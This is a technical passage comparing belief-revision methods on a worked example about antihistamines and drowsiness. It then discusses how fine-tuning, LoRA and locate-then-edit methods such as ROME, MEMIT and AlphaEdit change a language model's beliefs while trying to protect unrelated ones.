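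The result also depends on how the defaults are written, which Lehmann admits is probably a drawback. If the agent had a single default, "antihistamines typically cause drowsiness and relieve hay fever", then all three exceptional worlds would violate it equally. The agent would then have no reason to expect relief in a patient who stayed alert.

### Revising by an "implies" statement

The simplest way to enter the correction is as a plain statement, "a implies not-d". In logic this is true in every world except those where Sam took an antihistamine and is drowsy. In particular, it is true in all the not-a worlds. The three methods then give these orderings, where "not-a" stands for all four worlds without an antihistamine:

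| Rank | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not-a | not-a | not-a |
| 1 | a, d, h | a, d, h | a, not-d, h |
| 2 | a, d, not-h; a, not-d, h | a, not-d, h | a, not-d, not-h |
| 3 | a, not-d, not-h | a, d, not-h | a, d, h |
| 4 | | a, not-d, not-h | a, d, not-h |

Natural and restrained revision fail to make the correction. The most plausible world where Sam took an antihistamine is still the one where he is drowsy, so the agent keeps the old default. It changes only its belief about Sam, who it now thinks has taken no antihistamine.

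Lexicographic revision corrects the default. The most plausible antihistamine world is now a, not-d, h, so the agent believes that antihistamines typically leave people alert and still believes that they typically relieve hay fever. But among the four worlds where Sam took one, both drowsy worlds now come after both alert ones, which matters in unusual cases. Suppose the agent learns that Sam took an antihistamine and had either both drowsiness and relief or neither. Before the correction, it would have expected relief. Now a, not-d, not-h comes ahead of a, d, h, so the agent keeps its new belief about drowsiness and concludes that Sam got no relief.

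The losses are more serious when the example includes other drugs. Suppose the agent has a separate default that diphenhydramine causes drowsiness. Diphenhydramine is an antihistamine, so lexicographic revision puts every world where Sam took it and stayed alert ahead of every world where he took it and is drowsy. This reverses the diphenhydramine default too. The default "sedatives typically cause drowsiness" survives, but the agent now expects someone who took both a sedative and an antihistamine to be alert. After the revision, the agent expects anyone who took an antihistamine to be alert unless the circumstances logically imply drowsiness, which is closer to a universal rule than to a default.

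A gentler method doesn't help when the input is an "implies" statement. Chandler and Booth (2020) prove in *Revision by Conditionals* that lexicographic revision is the only method that always installs A ⇒ B when it revises by "A implies B". The proof assumes the AGM postulates, the first two Darwiche–Pearl postulates and the principle that logically equivalent inputs produce the same ordering.

The result follows because the same "implies" statement can be written in many ways. "If Sam took an antihistamine, he isn't drowsy" is false in the same worlds as "if Sam took an antihistamine and is either drowsy or unrelieved, he isn't drowsy". A method that always installs the matching default must therefore install both defaults. The second requires a, not-d, not-h to come ahead of both drowsy worlds, which is why the agent lost its belief about relief. A similar rewording exists for every world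 where the statement is true, so each of these worlds must come ahead of every world where it is false. The first two Darwiche–Pearl postulates keep the existing order within each group, so the method must be lexicographic revision.

### Revising by the default itself

Chandler and Booth's alternative is to revise by the default, A ⇒ B, and to treat the "implies" statement only as a first step. Their conditional revision works with any method for revising by plain statements:

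1. Revise by "A implies B" using the chosen method.
2. In the resulting ordering, find the most plausible worlds where A and B are both true.
3. Take those worlds and all others at least as plausible, and keep only the ones where "A implies B" is true.
4. Move the worlds kept in step 3 ahead of all the others, leaving the order within each group unchanged.

Here, the distance between two orderings is the number of pairs (x, y) for which one ordering makes x at least as plausible as y and the other does not. The procedure gives an ordering that accepts the default and keeps the order among the worlds where "A implies B" is true. Of all the orderings that do both, it is the closest to the one from step 1. If the chosen method is lexicographic revision, the later steps change nothing.

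For the antihistamine correction, A is a and B is not-d. With natural revision as the chosen method, the steps are:

1. Natural revision gives the first ordering in the table above.
2. The most plausible world where Sam took an antihistamine and is alert is a, not-d, h, at rank 2.
3. The worlds at rank 2 or better are the not-a worlds, a, d, h, a, d, not-h and a, not-d, h. Removing the two drowsy antihistamine worlds leaves the not-a worlds and a, not-d, h.
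4. These move to the front, which gives, from most to least plausible: not-a; a, not-d, h; a, d, h; a, d, not-h; a, not-d, not-h.

Restrained revision produces the same final ordering. The default is corrected, the default about relief survives, and a, d, h still ranks ahead of a, not-d, not-h. If drowsiness and relief go together for Sam, the agent expects both, as it did before.

This method also handles the diphenhydramine default well, because the result depends on where that default came from. If the agent has a separate default for diphenhydramine, a world where Sam takes it and stays alert violates two drowsiness defaults. A world where he takes another antihistamine and stays alert violates only one, so only the worlds with other antihistamines move forward, and the agent keeps the diphenhydramine default. If the agent expected drowsiness from diphenhydramine only because it is an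 antihistamine, both kinds of world violate one default and move forward together, and the agent now expects diphenhydramine to leave people alert.

After the correction, another default about antihistamines, a ⇒ C, holds exactly when (a and not-d) ⇒ C held before. This is because the most plausible antihistamine worlds are now the ones that were previously most plausible among those where the person is alert. The test works for both lexicographic and conditional revision. A developer could apply it before editing anything, by asking the model whether an antihistamine that doesn't make people sleepy would relieve hay fever. If the answer is yes, the relief default should survive. If the model's answers imply that such a drug wouldn't help anyone sleep, the default "an antihistamine at bedtime typically helps people sleep" should disappear. For the agent with one combined default for drowsiness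 and relief, the relief belief fails the test, so neither method would preserve it.

In one respect, however, conditional revision corrects too little. Suppose Sam takes an antihistamine and his hay fever doesn't improve. The agent still expects him to be drowsy, because a, d, not-h is ahead of a, not-d, not-h. The correction gives no reason to think the drug makes people sleepy when it fails to work. The problem arises because, as Liberatore says of natural revision, the method accepts new information only in the most plausible circumstances that allow it. His alternative, uncontingent revision, puts every world where A and B are true ahead of every world where A is true and B is false. That would correct the prediction about Sam, but it would also reverse the diphenhydramine default, as lexicographic revision does.

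### Did Sam take an antihistamine?

Both lexicographic and conditional revision leave only not-a worlds at rank 0. The agent had no opinion about whether Sam took an antihistamine, and now it believes that he didn't, although it has learned nothing about him.

This result follows from the AGM postulates when the input is "a implies not-d". The agent already believed "a implies d", which is true in every world at rank 0. The new statement doesn't contradict the agent's beliefs, because both statements can be true if Sam took nothing, so by Vacuity the agent keeps the old statement and adds the new one. Together they imply not-a. Chandler and Booth prove that their conditional revision always produces the same plain beliefs as revising by the "implies" statement, so it also makes the agent believe not-a.

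They regard this as a strength, and in some cases it is. Suppose you believe the light in the next room is on because the switch beside you is down. The owner tells you the switch is up when the light is on. You can see that the switch is down, so you conclude the light is off. This is *modus tollens*, reasoning from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A".

*Revision by Conditional Beliefs* (Boutilier and Goldszmidt, 1993) presents an earlier method that avoids the unwanted belief about Sam. It first removes the opposite default by moving the most plausible worlds where A and B are true up to the rank of the most plausible A worlds. Then it moves the most plausible worlds where A is true and B is false to a new rank just behind them. In the antihistamine example, the world a, not-d, h joins the not-a worlds at rank 0, and the world a, d, h drops to the new rank. The other worlds stay where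 they were. The agent now has the corrected default, still expects relief and has no opinion about whether Sam took anything.

Chandler and Booth object that this method rules out the reasoning about the light. If the agent believes A beforehand, it always ends up believing A and B, so you would have to conclude that the light is on and the switch is up, even though you can see that the switch is down. In another of their examples, a father believes that his two children chose different beds in a bunk bed. He has no idea who slept where, or which bed they would have shared if they had shared one. He then learns that if Akira slept on top, so did Bashir. He should infer that Akira took the bottom bed and Bashir the top one, and still have no idea which bed they would have shared. Conditional revision gives both results, but Boutilier and Goldszmidt's method gives neither, since it leaves open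 whether both slept on top and makes the top bed the likelier one if they shared.

Liberatore, by contrast, objects to keeping worlds where A is false ahead of those where A and B are both true. Worlds where A is false make "A implies B" true, but they are irrelevant to the default A ⇒ B, and this ordering treats them as if the new information had confirmed them. He accepts that the ordering is right in some applications, and argues that examples can show when a method works but not that it is always correct.

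The two sides use different kinds of "if". The light and bunk bed examples each involve one particular situation, where learning how two facts are connected can be evidence about either of them. The antihistamine correction is about a class of drugs, and whether those drugs typically cause drowsiness is not evidence about whether Sam took one, so the belief that he didn't is a mistake. This mistake may rarely matter in practice, because most questions about the effects of antihistamines already mention that someone took one. But a tester could check for it by asking, before and after an edit, how likely it is that a patient about whom nothing else is said has taken an antihistamine.

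### Replacing a default on the list

Another approach, based on Lehmann's closure, is to replace a ⇒ d with a ⇒ not-d and count each world's violations again. The new ordering puts the not-a worlds and (a, not-d, h) at rank 0, (a, d, h) and (a, not-d, not-h) at rank 1, and (a, d, not-h) at rank 2. The agent now expects the drug to leave people alert whether or not it relieves their hay fever, and it draws no conclusion about whether Sam took the drug.

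The table compares the methods, assuming the agent started with separate defaults for antihistamines, diphenhydramine and sedatives. "Earlier method" refers to the 1993 method that first removes the opposite default.

| What the agent is asked | Before | Lexicographic revision | Conditional revision | Earlier method | New list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam took an antihistamine. Is he drowsy? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
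| He took one and got no relief. Is he drowsy? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| He took one, and has both drowsiness and relief or neither. Does he have relief? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No opinion |
| He took diphenhydramine. Is he drowsy? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He took an antihistamine and a sedative. Is he drowsy? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No opinion |
| Nothing is known about Sam. Did he take an antihistamine? | No opinion | No | No | No opinion | No opinion |

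The new list does best overall. It keeps the diphenhydramine default because that default now describes an exception, which gives it higher priority. Its answer is weakest for the sedative, where the common-sense conclusion is drowsiness. The list has one default for drowsiness and one against it, with nothing to decide between them, so the agent would need another default about taking both drugs.

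The method needs a list, and nobody has one for a language model. Numbers can sometimes replace the list. *Strategic Principles for Revising Ranking Functions*, by Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues, gives each world a number for how implausible it is, so the gaps between ranks matter as well as the order. Its methods, called c-revisions, follow a principle of conditional preservation. In a revision by a plain statement, all the worlds where the statement is true must move by the same amount, and so must all the worlds where it is false. For a default, the groups are the worlds that confirm it, those that violate it and those to which it is irrelevant.

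In the three-statement example, one such shift gives the same ordering as the new list. Every world where Sam took an antihistamine and is alert moves one rank forward, every world where he took one and is drowsy moves one rank back, and worlds where he took none stay put. The relief default survives because the shift doesn't change the gap in rank between a relieved patient and an equally alert unrelieved one. Kern-Isberner and colleagues note that ranks can be understood as a logarithmic abstraction of probabilities, and a language model's answers come with probabilities. For diphenhydramine, though, the same shift leaves drowsiness and alertness tied, so the agent no longer expects drowsiness. A developer who wants to keep that default would have to include it in the correction.

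## Can revision theory guarantee that unrelated beliefs survive?

Under full-meet revision, an agent that learns Sam took an antihistamine can forget that Paris is in France. Makinson and Kourousias (2006) point out in *Respecting relevance in belief change* that even a method that gives up as little as possible can remove an unrelated belief. Suppose an agent believes that Sam took no antihistamine and that the library is open. It is then committed to "Sam took no antihistamine if and only if the library is open". On learning that Sam did take one, it could keep this statement and conclude that the library is closed. The AGM postulates allow both outcomes.

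### Parikh's relevance axiom

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposed an extra axiom to rule out such results. A belief set K splits into two subjects if K = Cn(x, y), where x and y have no basic statements in common. If the new information p uses only the vocabulary of x, the axiom requires

*K∗p = (Cn(x) ∘ p) + y*,

where ∘ is some way of revising within the vocabulary of x. The agent revises its beliefs about the first subject and adds y back unchanged. In the example, x is "Sam took no antihistamine" and y is "the library is open". After learning that Sam took one, the agent must believe that he did and that the library is open.

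The axiom applies only when the beliefs split into unrelated parts. In Parikh's example, someone believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, then meets Susan and finds that she isn't beautiful. The belief about Barbara should stay. But if the person believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, the two beliefs are connected, so the axiom doesn't apply.

Parikh proves that every belief set has a single finest division into subjects. This suggests the simple method of revising only the beliefs about subjects that the new information concerns. The axiom also makes the order of unrelated corrections irrelevant. Under full-meet revision, the order matters. An agent that hears that the library is open and then that Sam took an antihistamine keeps only the second report, but it keeps both if it hears them in the reverse order.

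Parikh doubted the last two AGM postulates and showed only that the axiom is compatible with the first six. Later work showed that it is compatible with all eight. Dalal's method, for example, satisfies the axiom and all eight postulates. It ranks worlds by the number of basic statements on which they differ from what the agent believes. Revision theory can therefore guarantee that unrelated beliefs survive a single revision.

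### The conflict with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates

The guarantee is harder to maintain over several revisions. Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki proved in *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* (2008) that, given the AGM postulates, the relevance axiom is inconsistent with each of the four Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Their proof used one belief set with three basic statements. Aravanis and colleagues extended the result in 2020 to every belief set that splits.

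Two basic statements are enough to show the conflict with the second postulate. The agent again believes that Sam took no antihistamine and that the library is open. It then receives a single report: "Sam took an antihistamine and the library is open." The table lists which of the agent's beliefs are false in each world.

| World | False beliefs before the report | False beliefs after the report |
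|---|---|---|
| no antihistamine, open | nothing | Sam |
| antihistamine, open | Sam | nothing |
| no antihistamine, closed | library | Sam and library |
| antihistamine, closed | Sam and library | library |

If one world has all of another's errors and more, the relevance axiom requires it to be less plausible. Otherwise, learning that the library is closed could change the agent's mind about Sam. The third world must therefore rank above the fourth before the report and below it afterwards. But the report is false in both worlds, and the second Darwiche–Pearl postulate doesn't allow a report to reorder worlds in which it is false.

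The relevance axiom and the second postulate conflict if the agent next learns that the library is closed. The axiom requires the agent to keep believing that Sam took an antihistamine, but the postulate requires it to respond as if it had never received the report, and so to believe that he took none.

Lexicographic revision satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, as *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (2018) notes, so it can't always satisfy the relevance axiom. If the starting order respects the axiom, the first revision satisfies it, because the new beliefs depend only on that order. The next revision can violate the axiom because it starts from the order the first one produced. In the example, lexicographic revision moves the second world to the front and keeps the third above the fourth, so the agent loses its new belief about Sam when it hears about the library.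 Natural and restrained revision do the same.

### Which side should give way?

Aravanis and colleagues argue that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates are too ambitious. They explain several standard examples of repeated revision in terms of relevance. Darwiche and Pearl used one of these examples to motivate their postulates. In it, a woman seems smart and rich, and evidence that she isn't smart, followed by evidence that she is, shouldn't change the belief that she is rich. Aravanis and colleagues say this belief survives because the two traits are irrelevant to each other. They give the same explanation for the red bird example, which others used to show that the postulates are too permissive. The library example supports their view, because a closed library is no reason to change one's mind about Sam.

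However, their proof for the first postulate suggests the opposite. Suppose the agent hears that Sam took an antihistamine or the library is closed, or both. It finds a closed library harder to believe, so it concludes that Sam took an antihistamine and the library is open. Then it learns that the library is closed. The first Darwiche–Pearl postulate requires it to return to believing that Sam took no antihistamine, which is sensible because the closed library fully accounts for the earlier report. The relevance axiom requires it to keep believing that he took one, although it no longer has any reason to believe this.

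The axiom goes wrong here because it applies only to what the agent believes outright. "Sam took an antihistamine" and "the library is open" share no vocabulary, so the belief set splits into separate parts. But the agent's reasons for the two beliefs are connected, and that connection appears only in the ordering of less plausible worlds.

### Splitting the whole ordering

Kern-Isberner and Brewka, in *Strong Syntax Splitting for Iterated Belief Revision*, apply the idea of splitting to the whole ordering. They use the numerical rankings that c-revisions work on. A ranking κ splits into two subjects if each world's number is the sum of a number for each subject:

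*κ(world) = κ₁(first subject) + κ₂(second subject)*.

Kern-Isberner and Brewka's version of the axiom also takes a set of statements as input, each about one subject. If the ranking splits, the agent must revise each part by its own statement and add the results. They prove that c-revisions satisfy both this axiom and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates.

This avoids the conflict by weakening the relevance axiom without changing the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. The 2020 theorem implies that c-revisions must still violate Parikh's original axiom in some cases. The weaker axiom applies less often because it requires the ranking to split as well as the belief set, and the information about each subject must be given as a separate statement.

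The second condition matters. For each new statement, a c-revision adds a penalty to every world where that statement is false. It then lowers all the worlds' numbers equally until the best world's number is 0. The next table uses the smallest penalties that make the agent accept the news about Sam and the library.

| World | Before | After one combined statement | After two separate statements |
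|---|---|---|---|
| no antihistamine, open | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| antihistamine, open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| no antihistamine, closed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| antihistamine, closed | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The agent forms the same beliefs whether it receives two separate statements or one combined statement. But if it then learns that the library is closed, it keeps its belief about Sam only if the statements were separate, because the ranking no longer splits after the combined one. This is a reason for a developer with two unrelated corrections to enter them as two statements, even in a single revision.

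The weaker axiom also handles the "or" report correctly. That report connects the two subjects, so the ranking stops splitting and the axiom no longer guarantees that the belief about Sam survives.

Lexicographic revision protects unrelated beliefs better than the 2008 result might suggest. Suppose the plausibility ordering splits, meaning that comparisons about Sam don't depend on what is true of the library, and vice versa. Revising by a statement about Sam alone then moves worlds forward regardless of the library, so the new ordering splits too. Natural and restrained revision don't have this property. They move only the most plausible antihistamine worlds, and the library is open in all of those. If the agent then learns that the library is closed, it goes back to its old view of Sam.

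### Conditional preservation

Correcting a default requires a rule for inputs of the form A ⇒ B. C-revisions follow such a rule, the principle of conditional preservation: worlds move by the same amount if they stand in the same relation to the new default. Kern-Isberner (2003), in *A thorough axiomatization of a principle of conditional preservation in belief revision*, formulates the principle for both probabilities and rankings, and for several new defaults at once. Sezgin (2023), in *A Conditional Perspective of Belief Revision*, says the principle implies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates and extends them to revision by defaults.

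Whether a world confirms or violates "antihistamines typically do not cause drowsiness" does not depend on whether the library is open. So if the ranking splits between medicines and libraries, the correction leaves every default about libraries unchanged. The new default also holds whether the library is open or closed.

Chandler and Booth's conditional revision handled the diphenhydramine default well, but it fails the second part of this test when it starts from natural or restrained revision. Suppose the agent also believes that the library is open. For worlds where Sam took an antihistamine and the library is open, the method now ranks Sam being alert as more plausible than Sam being drowsy. It leaves the closed-library worlds in their old order, with drowsy ahead of alert. If the agent then learns that the library is closed, it will again expect antihistamines to make people drowsy.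 The AGM postulates and rational monotony permit this because the agent regards a closed library as abnormal.

### When subjects share vocabulary

Sedatives and antihistamines are harder to separate than medicines and libraries, because the defaults about the two drug types share the statement "Sam is drowsy". An axiom that requires separate vocabularies therefore doesn't protect the sedative default.

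A kinematics principle offers unrelated beliefs some protection by dividing the problem into cases. In probability theory, the principle is that changing the probability of a fact should not needlessly change probabilities conditional on that fact. In *A kinematics principle for iterated revision*, Kern-Isberner, Sezgin and Beierle (2022) connect the principle with conditional preservation and extend it to belief revision. The agent divides possible worlds into exclusive cases and revises its beliefs within each case separately.

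Here the two cases are that Sam took an antihistamine and that he didn't. The correction is irrelevant to every world in the second case, so those worlds all move by the same amount. The agent must therefore still expect drowsiness in someone who took a sedative and no antihistamine. If it also still expects sedative users to have taken no antihistamine, the general default about sedatives survives. The correction may reasonably change what the agent expects of someone who took both drugs, because that person belongs to the first case.

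Another approach allows subjects to overlap. Kern-Isberner, Heyninck and Beierle, in *Conditional Independence for Iterated Belief Revision*, call two subjects independent given a shared part if, once that part is settled, learning about one subject makes no difference to the other. With x for the shared part and y and z for the two subjects, the condition is

*κ(x, y, z) = κ(x, y) + κ(x, z) − κ(x)*.

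C-revisions preserve conditional independence between subjects when the new information is compatible with it. How much this helps depends on what the subjects share. For example, drowsiness and relief are both linked to the antihistamine. If they are independent given whether Sam took one, a correction about drowsiness can't disturb the default belief about relief.

The condition is less useful for antihistamines and sedatives, which both cause drowsiness. It protects the agent's inferences from drowsiness to sedative use, but the default goes from sedative use to drowsiness. The condition also often fails for two causes of the same effect. If Sam is unexpectedly drowsy, the agent may suspect that he took one drug or the other. Learning that he took a sedative removes the agent's reason to suspect an antihistamine, so the two are not independent given drowsiness.

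Lynn, Delgrande and Peppas (2022), in *Using Conditional Independence for Belief Revision*, treat these independence judgements as information about the domain that a revision should take into account, and show that doing so is compatible with the AGM postulates. To make such a judgement about the relief default, a developer would need evidence that antihistamines relieve hay fever by a different mechanism from the one that makes people sleepy.

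A more basic difficulty with defining "unrelated" by vocabulary is that the same beliefs can split differently depending on which statements are treated as basic. In Parikh's example, two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to the cinema together. Their father believes that neither is home, then learns that Uma is. If the basic statements are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", the relevance axiom requires him to keep believing that Vikram is out. If they are "Uma is home" and "either both are home or neither is", it requires him to keep the second statement and conclude that Vikram is home too. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) responds by defining language independence and generalising the axiom. Makinson and Kourousias doubt that there is a good theoretical reason to give basic statements such importance, and think that violating Parikh's criterion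 is sometimes acceptable.

A language model makes the choice even harder, because nobody has given it a list of basic statements. If we treat "antihistamines typically cause drowsiness" as an indivisible statement, even the advice not to drive after taking antihistamines counts as unrelated. If we break it into smaller statements about drugs, symptoms and people, nearly every belief about medicine is connected to it. The beliefs may then not split into separate groups at all, in which case Parikh's axiom places no constraint on the revision. Aravanis (2023) addresses this gap by defining relevance for individual sentences, so that the definition also applies to belief sets that don't split.

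### The guarantee to ask for

Conditional preservation is the best of these guarantees for correcting a single default. It doesn't require dividing the model's beliefs into subjects beforehand, and it protects relationships that the correction gives no reason to change. It also extends naturally to probabilities, where situations that relate to the new default in the same way should keep their relative odds.

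A tester can measure this. The odds that hay fever improved among people who took an antihistamine and stayed alert, and the odds of drowsiness among people who took a sedative and no antihistamine, should both be the same before and after the edit. The new default should also hold when the question mentions an unrelated surprise, such as a closed library.

The diphenhydramine default still needs its own place in the correction, and c-revisions can take both defaults at once.

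## How do fine-tuning and model editing change a belief?

Revision theory corrects a default by re-ranking worlds. A language model has no ranking that a developer could edit directly, so the developer has to either change its weights or intervene while it is answering. The methods differ mainly in how they try to protect the model's other beliefs.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning starts from example texts. To correct the antihistamine default, a developer might supply the prompt "Antihistamines typically make people feel" and the target "alert". The model gives every token v a score, z(v), called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss:

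*L = −log p(target) = −z(target) + log Σ exp z(v)*,

where the sum runs over all tokens. The loss approaches 0 as the target's probability approaches 1. At each step, the training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In full fine-tuning, every weight can move.

This loss rewards only the target and has no term for sedatives or hay fever. Developers can limit how far the weights move by taking small steps and stopping early, and they can mix in other text. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) points out that the loss falls just as much when the other tokens' logits drop as when the target's logit rises. It also keeps falling as the probability of "alert" rises, long after "alert" has become the most likely answer.

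Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers by leaving a weight matrix W unchanged and adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, then B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) gives about 7.4 million numbers for a rank-16 adapter on Llama 3 8B, roughly 0.1% of the model's weights.

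A LoRA adapter of rank 16 can respond to only 16 directions in its input, so it doesn't change the layer's output for any input perpendicular to all of them. But training chooses those directions to lower the loss, without regard to which beliefs should stay the same. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) used LoRA to teach Llama 3 8B false facts one after another. After 300 edits the model gave the new answer in 48% of cases, and after 5,000 it never did.

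### Writing a fact into one layer

Locate-then-edit methods look for the part of a model that stores a fact and change only that part. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, a list of numbers, by adding the outputs of two components. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately.

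Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts with a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the hidden states.
2. Run it again with random noise added to "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run with one recorded hidden state put back, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

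Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs had a much larger effect than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that the second weight matrix of an MLP works like a memory. It takes in a key that identifies the subject and outputs a value that encodes the recalled facts.

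ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) takes a subject, a prompt and a new answer. It computes the key by averaging over short random texts that end in the subject. It then searches for a value that makes the new answer likely while barely changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value.

This design protects beliefs about other subjects better than other beliefs about the same subject. "Antihistamines typically cause drowsiness" and "antihistamines typically relieve hay fever" have the same subject, so the model looks both up with nearly the same key. The new value has to encode the corrected belief about drowsiness and everything else the model retrieves about antihistamines at that point. Only the search for this value protects the belief about hay fever, and it checks a single prompt, such as "antihistamines are a".

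Causal tracing also probably doesn't show where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between where tracing locates facts and where editing them works.

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of the model GPT-J.

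### The trade-off in one formula

Many locate-then-edit methods solve versions of a single problem, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, set out. Let Δ be the change to the matrix. Put the keys to be edited in the columns of a matrix K₁, the desired changes to their values in R, and the keys to be protected in K₀. A perfect edit would have ΔK₁ = R and ΔK₀ = 0. Since both may not be possible, the method minimises

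*‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²*.

The first term is the error on the target, the second is the change on protected inputs, and λ sets how much the second counts. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero:

*(ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0*.

Collecting the terms in Δ gives Δ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ, and so

*Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹*.

MEMIT's update for one layer depends on K₀K₀ᵀ, where the columns of K₀ are the keys for the associations the model already stores. Nobody can list all of these keys, so MEMIT estimates K₀K₀ᵀ from a sample of text. The update strongly protects a belief if keys similar to its own are common in that sample.

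Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the trade-off. Suppose the key for antihistamines is (1, 0), the key for sedatives is (0.6, 0.8) and the key for nasal sprays is (0.8, −0.6). Let r be the change in the value for antihistamines that would correct the belief. An update r(a, b) shifts the value for a key (x, y) by (ax + by)r.

| Protected keys | Update | Shift for antihistamines | Shift for sedatives | Shift for nasal sprays |
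|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r(1, 0) | r | 0.6r | 0.8r |
| Sedatives | r(1, −0.75) | r | 0 | 1.25r |
| Sedatives and nasal sprays, weight 1 | r(0.5, 0) | 0.5r | 0.3r | 0.4r |

With nothing protected, the smallest update that makes the full edit is r(1, 0). It also shifts the value for sedatives by 0.6r, because the sedatives key overlaps with the target key by 0.6. Protecting sedatives removes this shift and still makes the full edit, but it increases the shift for nasal sprays from 0.8r to 1.25r, which a tester who checked only sedatives would miss.

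Once both other keys are protected, only half of the edit is made. The two protected keys are perpendicular and span the whole space, so any key, including the target, is a combination of them. An update that left both unchanged would therefore have to be zero. Adjusting λ scales the edit to r/(1 + λ), but sedatives still shift by 0.6 times the target's change.

ROME treats the same problem differently. It insists on the full edit and then minimises the disturbance to protected keys:

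*Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*,

where k is the target key and C = K₀K₀ᵀ. With both other keys protected, this gives r(1, 0), exactly as if nothing were protected. So in this example ROME corrects the belief fully and disturbs the others, while MEMIT does half of each.

These small disturbances add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT one fact at a time and found that the damage to neighbouring facts grew steadily. With MEMIT, the model lost about a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

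### Null-space methods

If the protected keys don't span the space, an update can leave the outputs for all of them unchanged. It does this by staying in the null space, the set of directions perpendicular to every protected key. When only sedatives are protected, the null space is the line along (0.8, −0.6), and the update r(1, −0.75) in the table lies on that line.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) applies this idea to language models. It computes a matrix P that removes any part of an update that would act on protected keys, then looks for the best edit among updates of the form ΔP. The objective has three terms:

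*‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²*.

The first makes the new edits, the second protects the keys Kₚ of earlier edits, and the third keeps the update small. If P were exact, ΔPK₀ would be zero and the protected values could not change.

In practice P can't be exact. Liu, Liu and Li note that the protected keys in a real layer usually span the whole space, which leaves no direction free for an edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free when the sampled keys hardly use it, meaning that its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below about 0.02. In the two-dimensional example, if nasal sprays came up very rarely in the sample, AlphaEdit would treat their direction as free, and an edit could shift their value by as much as 1.25r. Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3, Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's unintended change to protected values kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's.

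Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that, at its default setting, the projection P is almost the identity matrix, so it removes almost nothing. When they switched the projection off and kept the penalty on the size of the update, the results on Llama 3 hardly changed, but weakening that penalty made performance collapse. A stricter projection protected other facts better but made the edits less successful, as the third row of the table would suggest.

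In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced the method's main editing scores on the original three models. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and results on newer models were uneven. They attribute the stability to the null-space projection. But they compared edited models only with unedited ones, which can't separate the projection's effect from that of the size penalty, and Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the penalty accounts for most of the stability.

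*FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes two newer methods. EvoEdit lets the null space change as edits accumulate, and LOKI is designed for long sequences of edits without a stored memory. BetaEdit restores MEMIT's penalty on protected keys to the objective and recomputes P every 1,000 edits so that it also covers earlier corrections. After 10,000 single edits with BetaEdit, Llama 3 still gave the new answer in 73.2% of cases, compared with none under AlphaEdit. Removing either change reduced the figure to zero.

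According to the BetaEdit paper, the method struggles when several edits share a subject. This matters for defaults because a developer who reverses the drowsiness default and restates the hay fever default, to be safe, is making two edits with almost the same key.

FisherEdit drops the projection and protects individual weights instead. It replaces the penalty on protected keys with

*λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²*,

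where Δᵢⱼ is the change to one weight and Fᵢⱼ measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. Yang and colleagues estimate the sensitivities from 1,000 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. For small updates, half the sum approximates how far the model's output probabilities move on text like the sample, so the penalty is closer than a projection to what a developer cares about. On Llama 3 the gain over AlphaEdit was small, with specificity rising from 73.25 to 75.68. The choice of questions also matters, since weights that affect only beliefs the exam never tests will look safe to change.

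### Can an edit be both perfectly local and fully general?

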